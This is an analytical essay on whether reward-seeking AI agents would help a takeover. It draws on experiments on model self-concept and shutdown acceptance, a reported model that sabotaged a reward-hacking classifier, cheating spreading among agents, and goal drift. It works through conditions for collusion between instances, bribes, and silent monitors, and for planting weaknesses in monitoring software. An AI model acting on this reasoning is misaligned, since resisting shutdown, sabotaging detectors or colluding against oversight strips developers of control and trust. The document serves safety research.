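Before a model's reinforcement learning begins, it learns from text that usually treats an AI system as a single thing with a name. For example, people write that Claude refused a request, not that one of many instances did. Developers may then train the model to have a consistent character. Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have in a document called a constitution, and aims to give the model a stable identity. Woodruff and Mallen argue that if most reinforcement learning comes after this stage, a model may start out seeing itself as its weights, or as everything called Claude. A model that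 then began to seek reward might seek it for all its instances.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested how easily a model's idea of itself can change. They fine-tuned five open-weight models to identify with one of five things: their weights, their running instance, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to and when it ceases to exist. They removed anything that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement. They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose among set options.

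| Version | Says an identical copy is "me" | Approves making a copy that brings no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | Under 1% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 45% |
| Instance | 0% | 24% |

The original models' answers are evidence against the idea that existing text already teaches models to see their copies as themselves. But a small amount of further training greatly changed those answers and also affected whether the models would accept being shut down. When an identical copy would take over the work, the original models approved of the shutdown 47% of the time, compared with 74% for the version trained to identify with its weights. When an unrelated model would take over, the figures were 58% and 18%.

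In another scenario, the model had built a more capable successor and had to choose how to set it up. The original models made the successor follow the operator's instructions in 96% of answers. The versions trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of theirs. A reward-seeker in that position could pass its aim on to a model that the developer might use for years.

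Developers could try to use the same kind of training to narrow a model's idea of itself, but an agent that wants its own instance to survive may resist being shut down, even if it doesn't care about any other copy. The version trained to identify with its running instance rejected a proposal to end that instance 52 percentage points more often than the original models did, and it approved a handover to an identical copy only 11% of the time.

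These experiments measured what models chose in written scenarios. Hao and Ho used one random seed for training and gave the models no tools or real opportunity to copy themselves. They also didn't test reward-seekers. A model could call a copy "me" without caring about the copy's score.

Training also can't select against concern for copies or later episodes unless that concern sometimes lowers the agent's score. Suppose every copy repairs a different program in its own sealed environment, and nothing it does affects any other copy. An agent that wants reward for all its copies then does best by maximising its own score, as an on-episode reward-seeker would, so both agents submit the same work and receive the same updates. Woodruff and Mallen think that current training mostly lacks interactions between episodes, so a beyond-episode reward-seeker might survive it without having to hide what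 it wants.

If episodes do interact, a far-sighted agent may protect its aim by concealing it. The agent in the confession example might realise that a denial will earn a low score and that the resulting update could remove its concern for its copies. It would then confess, accept the loss of the flaw and wait for a better opportunity. Researchers call this goal-guarding. The agent has to understand how training will change it, plan around this and carry out the plan well enough to keep its aim.

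Goal-guarding is easier for a reward-seeker in some ways, since it already pays attention to how people judge its work and so has much of the knowledge it needs. But Woodruff and Mallen also give reasons why goal-guarding may fail. A paperclip maximiser has little reason to take risks during training because it knows it can't make many paperclips there. A beyond-episode reward-seeker, by contrast, could help its copies at any time, for instance by denying that they cheated, and each time it does so, the update works against it.

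The two kinds of reward-seeker also differ very little internally, since both want reward and differ only in whose reward they want. A small change in the weights that narrowed the agent's idea of itself might stop it from caring about its copies and later episodes, so training could remove that concern before the agent learned to hide it. An equally small change could bring the concern back, so the narrower motive may not last.

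Developers might also accidentally widen what an agent cares about. In the online discussion, Christiano pointed out that if developers noticed an AI taking over a data centre and trained it not to, the result could be an AI that takes power and keeps it. Ngo replied that a few such cases would have little effect compared with the rest of training, and might only teach a model specific rules such as leaving data centres alone.

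### Woodruff and Mallen's estimates

Woodruff and Mallen tentatively estimate a 55% chance that a reward-seeking model deployed in the near future would seek reward only within its current episode. They give a 25% chance that it would seek reward beyond the episode and protect that goal, and a 20% chance that it would seek reward beyond the episode without protecting that goal. They add that a model of the last kind might be somewhat incoherent, as current models are.

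Some researchers think AI agents are more likely to seek only current-episode reward than to care about later episodes, because they expect models in the near future to be bad at goal-guarding, models' ideas of themselves to be easy to change, and training to include some interaction between episodes. They also note that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the current instance. However, they acknowledge that a goal-guarding model might do better when developers test models and choose which ones to release, because it would try to pass the tests.

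These figures are Woodruff and Mallen's judgements rather than calculations from data. They also assume that the model is a reward-seeker, so they don't measure how likely a model is to be a schemer with some other goal. By these figures, even a developer who was certain of having a reward-seeker would face a 45% chance that the takeover argument's premise about copies and later episodes is false.

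Observing a model's behavior could improve these odds a little, because a beyond-episode reward-seeker that doesn't hide its aim will sometimes help its copies openly. If developers could detect every such model and found no sign that theirs was one, the chance that it was an on-episode reward-seeker would rise from 55% to 55/80, or about 69%. The remaining 31% would be the chance that it was hiding its aim.

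### A model that weakened a detector

The clearest published example of a reward-hacking model acting against its developers' later interests comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through invented documents or through its instructions. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training in which they knew it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that this training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious people.

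The researchers then had the model work as a coding agent on the software for their own research project. In 12% of attempts, it tried to sabotage the code in a way that would have made cheating harder to detect. In one transcript, the researchers asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would look for reward hacking, and it reasoned about how to weaken them without being noticed.

Woodruff and Mallen treat the model's weakening of the classifier as weak evidence that it cared about what happened beyond the episode. The classifier would not judge the model's work in that episode, so an agent seeking only current-episode reward would have had no reason to weaken it, but an agent that wanted its copies to keep cheating would have.

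But the model might have sabotaged the classifier without caring about any copy's reward. Since its bad behaviour spread to many unrelated situations, it may have learned a general tendency to act as a hostile AI would. Or it may have mistakenly expected the classifier to judge its current work, and weakened it to protect its current score. The researchers also deliberately produced a model that cheats, by giving it knowledge of how to cheat and choosing environments with known flaws, so the 12% doesn't indicate how often ordinary training would have this result.

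A better test would give an agent a choice that depends only on which rewards it cares about, such as whether to lose a little of its own score to raise another copy's. Developers could vary whether the other copy shares the agent's weights, and check that the agent doesn't make the same sacrifice for an unrelated model. The grader gap of Højmark and colleagues doesn't test this, because it measures whose approval a model follows, not whose reward it wants.

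### Honest tests

If an agent cares about nothing after its episode, developers should be able to get it to reveal its bad behaviour with an honest test, which is a truthful offer of high reward for doing so. Carlsmith, who credits the idea to Holden Karnofsky, gives two forms. Developers could give a model control of every part of the process that assigns its reward and see whether it raises its reward to the maximum. Or they could reward it for being dishonest or harmful in a setting where it can do no damage, and give it good evidence that the reward is real. Redwood Research describes a version in which the model gets full control of its weights and training inside an isolated container.

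A trap makes a model believe that it has a real chance to escape or cheat unseen. A capable schemer may recognise the trap, or wait for a signal that its developers couldn't fake. Christiano's example is the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factorise when he proposed it. An honest test, by contrast, doesn't deceive the model, so it works only if revealing the bad behaviour is truly the model's best option.

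Suppose the repair agent expects a score of 0.90 for doing its job, and the developer offers a score of 1 for tampering with a grader in a sealed container. The agent knows that the developer will probably stop using it afterwards. An on-episode reward-seeker doesn't care about later use, so it takes the offer to gain 0.10. An agent that also counts its scores on 1,000 later jobs would risk losing about 900 to gain 0.10, so it declines.

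A schemer is harder to tempt, because developers don't know what it wants. Carlsmith suggests giving it a secure cluster of computers to use as it likes, but this wouldn't help a schemer whose goal can't be achieved there. A schemer might also prefer to wait. The schemer described earlier had a 10% chance of getting something it valued at 1,000, so it would reject any offer worth less than 100 to it if accepting meant giving up that chance.

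| Agent | Response to an offer it believes |
|---|---|
| On-episode reward-seeker | Accepts, since nothing after the episode matters to it |
| Beyond-episode reward-seeker that guards its aim | Usually declines, to protect later reward |
| Influence-seeker | Declines, since it wants developers to keep using it |
| Schemer | Declines unless the offer is worth more than its chance of later power |
| Model that wants what its developers want | Declines, unless it thinks that they want it to accept |

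The agent also has to believe the offer. Redwood Research asks how an agent could know that developers won't interrupt it as soon as it does something bad and train it to stop. The earlier condition for seizing control of reward applies, with the agent's trust in the promise replacing its chance of success. If a broken promise would leave it with a score of 0, an agent that expects 0.90 for declining has to be more than 90% sure that the developers will keep the promise. On a task it expects to fail, where declining would score 0.20, it only has to be more than 20% sure. So a test on an almost impossible task can work on an agent that has little trust in its developers.

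Redwood Research suggests that developers could build a reputation for honesty or train a model to believe them, but warns that both approaches might fail. Developers give models reason to doubt every offer if they plant false beliefs in them, as Højmark and colleagues did, or set traps for them. Confession training might help, because the model would see the developer keep the same promise thousands of times.

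Even a sincere offer can fail to include what the agent values. Carlsmith notes that if an agent cares about having its behaviour reinforced, a test that ends with training against the bad behaviour offers it nothing. Developers would have to actually reinforce that behaviour, perhaps in a copy that they then discard. If the agent instead cares about a number in a database, developers would have to set that number high and promise not to change it.

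An accepted offer is strong evidence that an agent seeks only on-episode reward, if the agent had reason to trust the offer. At odds of 55 to 25 between on-episode reward-seekers and those with a wider aim, the chance that a reward-seeking agent is the on-episode kind is 69%. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the on-episode kind and 10% of the others would accept a given offer. Acceptance then raises that chance to about 95%, and refusal lowers it to about 33%. But the agent may not be a reward-seeker at all, and an honest agent or a patient schemer would also refuse.

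Accepting the offer does not always show bad motives either. An obedient model may conclude that developers who offer a reward for tampering want it to tamper. The test is more informative if the model has clear instructions not to tamper and the reward is its only reason to do so.

Developers have other ways to notice an on-episode reward-seeker. Redwood Research suggests keeping some high-quality checks out of training, then using them to find work that scored well only because the model cheated. It also expects that such an agent might openly try to seize its reward during ordinary work. From these signs, developers could tell that something is wrong with the model's motives, but not whether it is a reward-seeker or a schemer that cheats to keep up its scores. Training a model until it stops accepting offers could make things worse, because it might only learn to distrust them or to hide.

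Accepting the honest test also can't rule out a slight wish for long-term power, the weight w in the earlier example. Suppose accepting would raise the agent's score from 0.5 to 1 but end its hopes of a takeover, worth 100w. The agent accepts if w is below 0.005, but in the earlier example a w just over 0.002 was enough to make sabotaging the monitoring software worthwhile. An agent with a w of 0.003 would therefore accept the test and still sabotage the software.

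## Whether indifferent agents can be paid to help a takeover

The argument also depends on its premise about rewards for helping, because an agent that cares about no other instance could still help one in exchange for a reward. If it loses nothing by helping, even a tiny reward could be enough.

An offer can motivate an on-episode reward-seeker to help a takeover only if it raises the agent's score before that score becomes final. Computing power or freedom next year would not motivate it, and neither would later reward, unless the agent thinks later edits to its score still count.

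Suppose the software repair agent expects a score of a from honest work, and helping a takeover would cost it c. With probability p, somebody then raises its score to 1. If nobody does, it keeps a − c. By the earlier rule for seizing control of reward, with p as the chance of success and a − c as the score after a failure, the agent will help if

p > c/(1 − a + c)

| Expected score from honest work (a) | Score lost by helping (c) | Chance of payment needed |
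|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 17% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 0.002 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 0 | Any chance at all |

Satiation helps here too, because an agent that expects a high score from ordinary work is harder to bribe. The agent in the last row has ten minutes to spare at the end of its job and would accept even a very small chance of payment.

### Trade between two instances

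The most obvious candidate to reward an indifferent agent for helping is another copy of the same model. Suppose one instance, the helper, can spend a few minutes helping another instance, the winner, gain control of the reward record. Each cares only about its own current reward. Once the winner has control, it could set the helper's score to 1 as well as its own.

An indifferent agent promised payment for helping a takeover has to consider whether the winner would pay after succeeding. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a problem of the same form, now known as Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller stranded in a desert promises a passing driver a large reward for a lift home, but can pay only on arrival and cannot lie convincingly. Once home, a purely self-interested traveller would gain nothing by paying. The driver foresees this and drives away, although both would have been better off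 if the traveller had been someone who pays.

Suppose a takeover has a 50% chance of succeeding while the helper's score can still be changed. The helper expects a score of 0.90 from honest work, or 0.88 if it helps and the winner doesn't reward it. If the reward is a score of 1, helping is better for it when the overall chance of being rewarded is above about 17%. It should therefore help if it thinks the winner is more than about 33% likely to reward it after taking control. If it were sure of that, its expected score would rise from 0.90 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.94.

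But by the time the winner is due to reward the helper, it has already set its own score to 1. Suppose that changing the helper's score would lower the winner's expected score by 0.0001, perhaps because it could use the time to protect its own score. A winner that follows causal decision theory judges an act only by what the act causes. Rewarding the helper can't cause help that the winner has already received and would only lower the winner's expected score, so the winner breaks its promise to every helper. The helper foresees this and does its repair job.

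Redwood Research says that reinforcement learning should in theory produce agents that see no reason to repay help they have already received. Suppose training included many episodes in which an agent had received help and could repay it. Agents that repaid would score 0.9999 and those that didn't would score 1, so the update would make repayment slightly less likely. Repayment would get no credit for the help, because the help came before the decision to repay.

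The same example shows how little this protects developers. A difference of 0.0001 in reward gives training almost nothing to work with, and few training episodes would put an agent in control of another's score in the first place. If the winner cares about the helper's score even slightly, say g times as much as its own, it will pay when

g × (1 − 0.88) > 0.0001

which means g need only be above about 0.0008. Redwood Research makes the same point without numbers. It thinks that a little regard for the other party, or just a rough habit of accepting cheap deals that benefit both sides, would be enough. A language model could easily have picked up such a habit from human writing, in which people generally return favours.

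The premise that the agent doesn't care about its copies has to hold almost exactly, because a model that would never sacrifice a hundredth of its score for a copy might still give up a ten-thousandth to repay one. If repaying took nothing from its score, even a perfectly selfish winner would be indifferent between repaying and not repaying, and a helper that put the chance of repayment at one half would help.

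Two copies of a model also have an advantage over Parfit's driver and traveller because they share the same weights, so the helper can predict what the winner will do by considering what it would do itself. They can therefore make a deal without communicating, but only if the model is inclined to repay help. Some decision theories also recommend repaying, because the winner's choice and the helper's prediction of it come from the same reasoning.

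Timing still limits the trade. If the helper's episode ends and its score is final before the winner gains control, even a generous winner has nothing to offer it. The helper must also expect to be scored. Redwood Research considers a reward-seeker that secretly starts an unmonitored copy of itself. The copy probably believes that nobody will train on what it does, so it has no clear reason to help the original. Redwood Research nevertheless thinks that the copy might help out of habit, or that the original might find a way around the problem.

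### Free-riding among many instances

A takeover would probably need many helpers, and each would prefer that the others take the risk. Suppose 100 instances could help, and each one that does adds half a percentage point to the chance of success, up to 50% if all of them help. If the takeover succeeds, the instances in control give everyone a score of 1, whether or not they helped. If it fails, those that stayed out get 0.90 and those that helped get 0.88.

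If all 100 help, each expects 0.94, which is better than the 0.90 they would get if nobody did. But consider one instance deciding what to do when the other 99 are helping. If it stays out, the chance of success falls only to 49.5%, and it expects

0.495 × 1 + 0.505 × 0.90 = 0.9495

which is more than 0.94. Every instance can make the same calculation, so none of them helps. Redwood Research describes this free-rider problem for agents that care only about the reward credited to a single action, and the structure is the same for instances that care only about their own episodes.

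The instances in control could solve the problem by paying only those that helped, which would make helping worth 0.94 and staying out 0.90. They would need to know who had helped, and Redwood Research expects that their judgements might be quite poor. If they recognised 80% of helpers and mistook 20% of the others for helpers, helping would still be better, at about 0.93 against 0.91. If they recognised only 60% and mistook 40%, helping would be worth 0.916 and staying out 0.920, so the instances deciding whether to help would return to their repairs.

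These numbers depend heavily on how much an agent loses by helping. If that loss fell from 0.02 to 0.002, helping would be clearly better for the agent even with the poorer judgements. Free-riding is therefore a serious obstacle only when a conspiracy requires a lot from each member.

### Bribes from ambitious AI systems and people

Redwood Research describes an adversary, human or AI, that promises reward to a fitness-seeker for helping it gain power over the developers. The adversary wants control of the company or the world, while the agent wants only reward, so the adversary can give the agent everything it wants while giving up almost nothing. The adversary could even be one unusual instance of the same model that has come to want power in the long term. A developer who showed that 999 of 1,000 copies seek only current-episode reward would not have ruled out this kind of takeover, because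 the last copy could recruit the others.

This objection directly challenges the payment premise without assuming any change in the agent's motive. The agent would help a takeover for the same reason it repairs software, which is to get reward in the current episode.

Redwood Research thinks such promises would probably be credible as long as the AI systems seemed capable of taking over, because keeping them would take so few resources. But that only removes a reason to break the promise without giving the payer a reason to keep it, which is what Parfit's traveller lacked. An ambitious payer has such a reason while its project is unfinished, because it will need more help and breaking a promise would make that harder to get. After a complete takeover it needs nobody, and the agent must again rely on the payer's goodwill or habit.

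A promise of reward after a takeover also comes too late for an agent with a one-hour episode and a closed record. The greater danger is someone who can change the score now, such as an employee or intruder with access to the system that stores it. They could set the agent's score to 1 within the hour, and the agent would value that score as much as one set by the developer. But in that case the developer has already lost exclusive control of the reward process. The payment premise therefore depends on the security of the score when adversaries try to reward the agent within the episode.

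A payer who controls the stored score may not have to respect the developer's scale. The highest mark in training might be 1, but the payer could enter 1,000. If the agent values that number at face value, the earlier rule becomes

p > c/(1,000 − a + c)

and a chance of payment of about 0.002% justifies losing 0.02. It isn't clear that a trained model would value a score a thousand times larger than any it had seen. One that stopped caring above 1 would be much harder to tempt.

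### Payers who never communicate

An agent might also act on incentives that nobody has offered it. Redwood Research thinks it plausible, though quite uncertain, that whoever ends up in power will reward AI systems that behaved as it would have wished, because doing so would take so few resources. An agent that expects AI systems to win could then start helping them without receiving any message. Redwood Research expects this reasoning to be most tempting when the agent's choice matters most, because the agent could guess that many parties would want to influence that choice.

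A post on the forum LessWrong, *secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability*, lists what an agent would need in order to respond to distant payers. It must know a great deal about its situation and about who else is active in the world. It must also work out that an outside party could control its reward, infer what that party wants, weigh the distant payment against immediate reward, and act without the developer noticing. Finally, it must care about reward beyond its current episode, since otherwise a later payment can't influence it.

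That last condition excludes the on-episode reward-seeker by definition. When payment comes after the episode, distant payers mainly weaken the argument for agents that already fail another of its premises, such as those that count reward from later episodes or reward given to their copies as their own. Redwood Research takes a similar view in its comparison of fitness-seekers, saying that those that care about distant calendar time might behave like schemers because they expect future AI systems to reward them. It classes such agents as schemers in that comparison.

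The exception is an agent whose score can still be changed. A payer who takes power before the developer's deadline for corrections could raise that score. After the deadline, the developer is committed to leaving the score alone, but a new power is not bound by that commitment and could change the score or train on the old episode again with a high reward. An agent that wants its actions reinforced, no matter when, might count that as payment.

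Redwood Research suggests that developers might delete the episode transcripts of AI systems that check the work of others, so that nobody could later train on exactly what those systems did. It expects developers to lose little by this, because they can correct a mistake by putting the same situation to the model again and training on the new answer. Someone determined to reward the agent might still find a more expensive way to do so, and Redwood Research is unsure how an agent would weigh that possibility.

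Developers could also make the problem worse by accident. Redwood Research says that rewarding agents for long-term results might make them more useful, but warns that it could also make them more responsive to long-term manipulation by others. An agent that has learned to work for a reward next month has reason to consider who will be in charge then.

The agent also has to guess who will win and what the winner will reward. If it is 90% confident that the developer will stay in control and 10% confident that AI systems will take over, and expects both to reward their supporters equally, it does better by supporting the developer. Redwood Research recommends making continued developer control look both likely and desirable to the agent. It also considers planting false beliefs about the developer's prospects, but expects side effects such as worse strategic advice.

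It is also doubtful that distant payers would pay, because by the time they have power, the agent has already made its choice and payment can't change it. A payer that considered only the effects of its actions would keep even the tiny amount involved. To expect payment, the agent has to believe that the future power will be grateful or will honour an unspoken bargain, which is a stronger assumption than that an adversary will honour an explicit promise.

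### Payers who may be running a simulation

Carlsmith sets aside as highly speculative the possibility that AI systems that have already taken over are simulating the agent and will reward it immediately for helping. Because this reward would arrive within the episode, it would count even for an agent with a one-hour horizon, a closed record and no concern for any copy of itself.

This idea is called anthropic capture, after anthropic reasoning, which draws inferences from the fact that one exists and has particular observations. If a future AI system ran a million simulations of the agent's present situation, only one in about a million agents in that situation would be real. An agent that believed this would conclude that it was almost certainly in a simulation and try to please whoever ran it.

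*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses the problem for a different kind of system, a model that only makes predictions, such as what a camera will show. A hostile superintelligence could run many simulations of that model to influence its predictions. If the model's predictions assumed that its data came from a simulation, it might predict that whoever ran the simulation was about to change the world suddenly. They could then make the model predict almost anything.

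For a reward-seeker, the question is how probable such a simulation has to be. Suppose the repair agent would lose 0.02 by helping in the real world, whereas in the hostile simulation helpers score 1 and all others score 0. If s is the probability the agent gives to that simulation, it should help when

s × 1 > (1 − s) × 0.02

or when s is above about 2%. That is a low bar for an agent that takes the idea seriously.

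But the agent has much better evidence for another kind of artificial environment. Developers really do run models in constructed settings, and in many of them would give a score of 0 for helping a takeover. Let t be the probability that the agent is in such a setting, where it expects 0.90 for honest work. Helping now pays only if

s > 0.90t + 0.02(1 − s − t)

If t is 50%, s has to exceed about 45%, so the agent would have to think a hostile simulation nearly as likely as an ordinary test by its own developer. An agent that has spent its whole existence in the developer's training environments has little reason to think so, though it might if it expected future AI systems to have vastly more computing power than today's developers.

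*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that a model may not represent the possibility that it is in a simulation, because doing so doesn't improve its performance in training. This argument is weaker for a reward-seeker than for a predictor, since noticing that a task is artificial can help an agent guess how a grader will score it. But an agent doesn't raise its training score by considering that a future AI system might be running the environment and rewarding help with a takeover. If it acted on that idea in training, it would lose reward, and the update would discourage that behavior.

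The hostile AI system also has to want to run the simulations. It would be spending computing power to influence decisions that earlier agents have already made, so it faces the traveller's question of whether to pay for something it already has. An agent that considers only what its actions cause can be influenced by the possibility that it is in a simulation, because there its help does cause its reward. The hostile system must instead see its own decision as linked to what the earlier agents expected of it.

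Setting this possibility aside is reasonable for current models, but it means the argument hasn't been shown to hold for all on-episode reward-seekers at every level of ability. Shortening episodes, closing records and deleting transcripts can't rule the possibility out, because the supposed payment doesn't depend on any of them.

### Reasons to inform, and training to ignore other payers

Selfish instances are easy to bribe, but their selfishness also makes it easy for the developer to win them back. Suppose an instance can report a bribe with as little effort as accepting it, and the developer gives a score of 1 for a report that proves true. The instance then compares the chance that the developer will deliver the score with the chance that the briber will deliver the bribe. The developer already controls the score and can deliver it within the hour, whereas the briber usually has to take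 over first.

A large conspiracy gives the developer many chances to learn of the plan. If each of 100 instances independently had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them stayed silent would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But copies of one model don't decide independently. An offer that persuades one will probably persuade most, and if one would report the plan, most would. The 0.6% estimate is therefore far too low, and a developer learns more by finding out how the model responds to such offers than by counting its instances.

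Reporting also doesn't help against a payer who never sends a message, because there is no offer to report. An instance could disclose that it was thinking about distant rewards, but only if the developer rewarded it for disclosing this.

The remaining reply is to train agents to respond only to the developer's incentives. Redwood Research outlines a proposal in which developers train several copies of an AI in situations that look identical, with reward functions designed by different people, and deploy only the copy trained on the developer's own. They also give the AI good reason to believe they are doing this. The idea seems to be that an agent can't tell from its surroundings whose reward applies. An agent that tried to satisfy every possible reward function would score worse under the developer's than one that ignored the others, so training the developer's copy would favour ignoring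 them.

Developers could also state the rule in the document that describes how the model should behave, or give the model practice with hypothetical cases and staged temptations. Redwood Research includes the same property in a broader proposal that developers who expect some reward-seeking to emerge deliberately instil a comparatively safe form of it. However, drawing a model's attention to reward could make reward-seeking more common.

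None of these methods can be tested on an offer from an AI system that has taken over or is about to, which is the case that matters most. Developers would have to infer from small, staged bribes how an agent will respond to a large, credible one. Redwood Research still lists basic questions for research, including whether models trained to seek reward think about who will be in a position to reward them, and how they treat the idea that they are in a simulation built to influence them. It suggests devoting about 5% of the work on fitness-seeking to studying susceptibility to this kind of manipulation.

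## Whether the limited motive lasts through training and use

Suppose a developer has good evidence, just before release, that the repair agent wants only current-episode reward. The argument that the agent lacks a takeover motive depends on this staying true. After release, the agent may work for months, often with no grader running, while the developer retrains it in response to problems.

### When no reward is coming

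If the company switches off the grader and sells access to the finished model, customers still send in faulty programs, but nobody scores the repairs or updates the model. An agent that wants only a high score then has nothing obvious to pursue. Redwood Research thinks such an agent's behaviour would be hard to predict, possibly even for the agent itself.

The agent might carry on as if it were in training. It can't rule this out, because developers may save its transcripts and train on them later, and tests often look like real work. Redwood Research describes two ways of handling the doubt. A conditioning agent does whatever would score best if this were a training episode, however strong the evidence that it isn't. A non-conditioning agent gives reward only as much weight as the chance that it is in training. Let t be that chance, R the score an action would earn in training and M how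 well the action serves the agent's other motives. The agents then choose the action with the highest value of

conditioning: R + M

non-conditioning: t × R + M

Suppose the repair agent slightly prefers to finish early. The early finish from skipping its final check is worth 0.05 to it, but skipping would lower its expected score by 0.10. A conditioning agent always does the check, while a non-conditioning agent skips it once t falls below 50%.

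Training favours the conditioning agent if the other kind sometimes mistakes training for real use, makes less effort and loses reward. But Redwood Research notes that this pressure may be weak. If t never fell below 60% during training, both agents would always do the check and receive the same updates. They would behave differently only after release, when t might fall to 5%.

Some evidence suggests that models adjust to whether anyone is grading. *Why do models task game* (2026), a study of why models exploit loopholes in their tasks, found that the behaviour of one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. This fits both a non-conditioning agent and a conditioning agent that uses such clues to work out what a grader would look for.

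The argument against takeover motives is strongest for a conditioning agent. If its training consisted of one-hour jobs, it will probably imagine a one-hour job, and a takeover in six months will still be worth nothing to it. A non-conditioning agent's behavior depends on its other motives, which could be good. Redwood Research suggests that a slightly virtuous agent might do better safety research once it stopped thinking about its score.

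An agent might also reflect on what it wants and settle on a new goal. Redwood Research imagines an agent that notices how much its work has changed its surroundings and knows that its developers don't train it on data from real use. Its choice of goals could then matter enormously, so it has reason to think it over. An aim such as "maximise current reward" may not survive this reflection, because it gives little guidance in unfamiliar situations, such as having complete control of the reward process. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) calls this process reflective goal-formation and lists it as one of three ways a model's goals could change after release.

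Developers could avoid the puzzle by continuing to train the model on its real use, but online training can lengthen the episode.

### A small long-term aim

A trained model is unlikely to have a single pure motive. The earlier example of the hidden weakness in the monitoring software gave the agent a small weight w on everything a schemer hopes to gain from a takeover. It planted the weakness if 0.10w was greater than 0.02, the score it would lose. A non-conditioning agent counts that loss only in proportion to t, so it plants the weakness when

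0.10w > 0.02t, or w > 0.2t

| Chance the agent gives to being in training (t) | Long-term weight (w) at which it plants the weakness |
|---|---|
| 100% | above 0.2 |
| 10% | above 0.02 |
| 1% | above 0.002 |

A test in which the developers truthfully offer a reward would probably miss this. An agent that believes them has a t close to 100%, and its other motives have the least influence when t is that high. The agent described earlier, with a w of 0.003, accepted the test but would plant the weakness in real use if its t fell to 1%.

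Conditioning doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can sometimes undermine safety work while giving up almost no reward. If planting the weakness didn't lower the score, any w above zero would be enough, even at a t of 100%.

The same applies to a model that monitors other copies. If the monitor is sure that an attack is real and that the developers will never recognise it, it may expect the same score whether or not it raises the alarm. A very slight wish for AI systems to gain power could then lead it to stay silent.

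### How one instance could change the others

An agent could acquire a long-term aim after release. Redwood Research suggests that an instance might do so by chance, by reflecting on its motives, or because somebody gives it a very ambitious task. Concealment could also lead to such an aim. An agent that hides a failed test may have to alter a log, and then mislead whoever asks about the log. Each step gives it more to lose from discovery and more reason to care about what humans find out later.

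An ambitious long-term aim is more likely to spread than a short-sighted one. An on-episode reward-seeker that left a note urging later instances to maximise their current reward would use up time and gain nothing. An agent with a long-term aim gains if later instances share it, because more copies will then be working towards it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky" for this reason.

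The aim could spread through chat channels, shared code or training updates from real use. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* focuses on long-term memory, meaning notes that persist across many tasks and that later instances read. An agent's working memory disappears when its task ends.

A single instance with a long-term aim may be enough to start spreading it to others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one job in a million gives an instance such an aim. A company that runs a million jobs then has a 63% chance of at least one such instance. If that instance writes a note that 50 others read, and 4% of them adopt the aim and write similar notes, each instance passes the aim to two more, and the tenth round adds 1,024. If only 20 instances read each note, each passes the aim to 0.8 others on average, and the spread stops after about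 five instances in all.

An AI that seeks only current-episode reward would have little reason to resist coming to care about later rewards too. The change need not affect how it does its current job, so its current score wouldn't fall.

Redwood Research itself questions this, saying that long-term aims may not give an agent the strongest reason to shape later motives, since an agent with a firm rule against becoming misaligned would also try to protect that rule. A commenter on the essay on countermeasures also argued that whatever spreads first should resemble the faults developers already see in training, such as careless work and cheating, rather than a desire for power. The reply was that dangerous aims would come from ambitious tasks or from reflection, which training may not reproduce.

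*Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* (2026) makes the more hopeful argument that an aim can spread only through things developers could inspect, such as memory files and shared code repositories. But it also mentions research suggesting that models may influence one another through paraphrased text that might look harmless to an inspector.

### What is known about drift

Redwood Research calls its analysis inherently speculative and says much of it might be wrong. It considers spread during use the most plausible way for current AI systems to become consistently hostile, but still thinks this is quite unlikely because the systems are too unreliable.

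Experiments have tested parts of this argument. In a technical report on goal drift, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing pressures over more than 100,000 tokens of text. All the agents drifted further from the goal in long tasks that required them to adapt under pressure. This seemed to happen partly because they increasingly copied earlier patterns in the text as it grew longer.

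Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages and news urged it to reduce emissions. At each step, the researchers measured drift as

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_other) / B_total

where B_goal is the money in stocks that served the instructions, B_other is the money in stocks that served the rival aim and B_total is the whole budget. An agent with 80% of its money in the right stocks scores 0.2, and one with all of it in the wrong stocks scores 1. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model stayed at about zero for 30 steps.

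The researchers then had the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered, though only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. The size of the effect changed a lot when the researchers ran the test in a simulated hospital emergency room.

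So an agent that keeps its goal when working alone can still adopt a changed goal from another agent's record, which must happen for such goals to spread through shared memory. But these models inherited a complete transcript, which probably influenced them more than a note in a shared file would. Their goal also came from written instructions, not from training, and none of them tried to convert other agents.

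Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes how cheating spread among agents working together. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 open mathematics problems. Whenever one submitted a successful solution, its file went into a library all of them could read. One agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the evaluation system, and the method spread through the library and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others challenged the cheating. No human had intervened to encourage the cheating or to stop it.

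The incident shows how quickly one agent's discovery can become common practice. But the exploit presumably helped each agent that copied it get credit for its own work, so even agents with very short horizons had a reason to copy it. An aim that benefits agents only years later gives them no such immediate reason to adopt it, and it is unknown whether it would spread as easily.

### Training against the faults that developers notice

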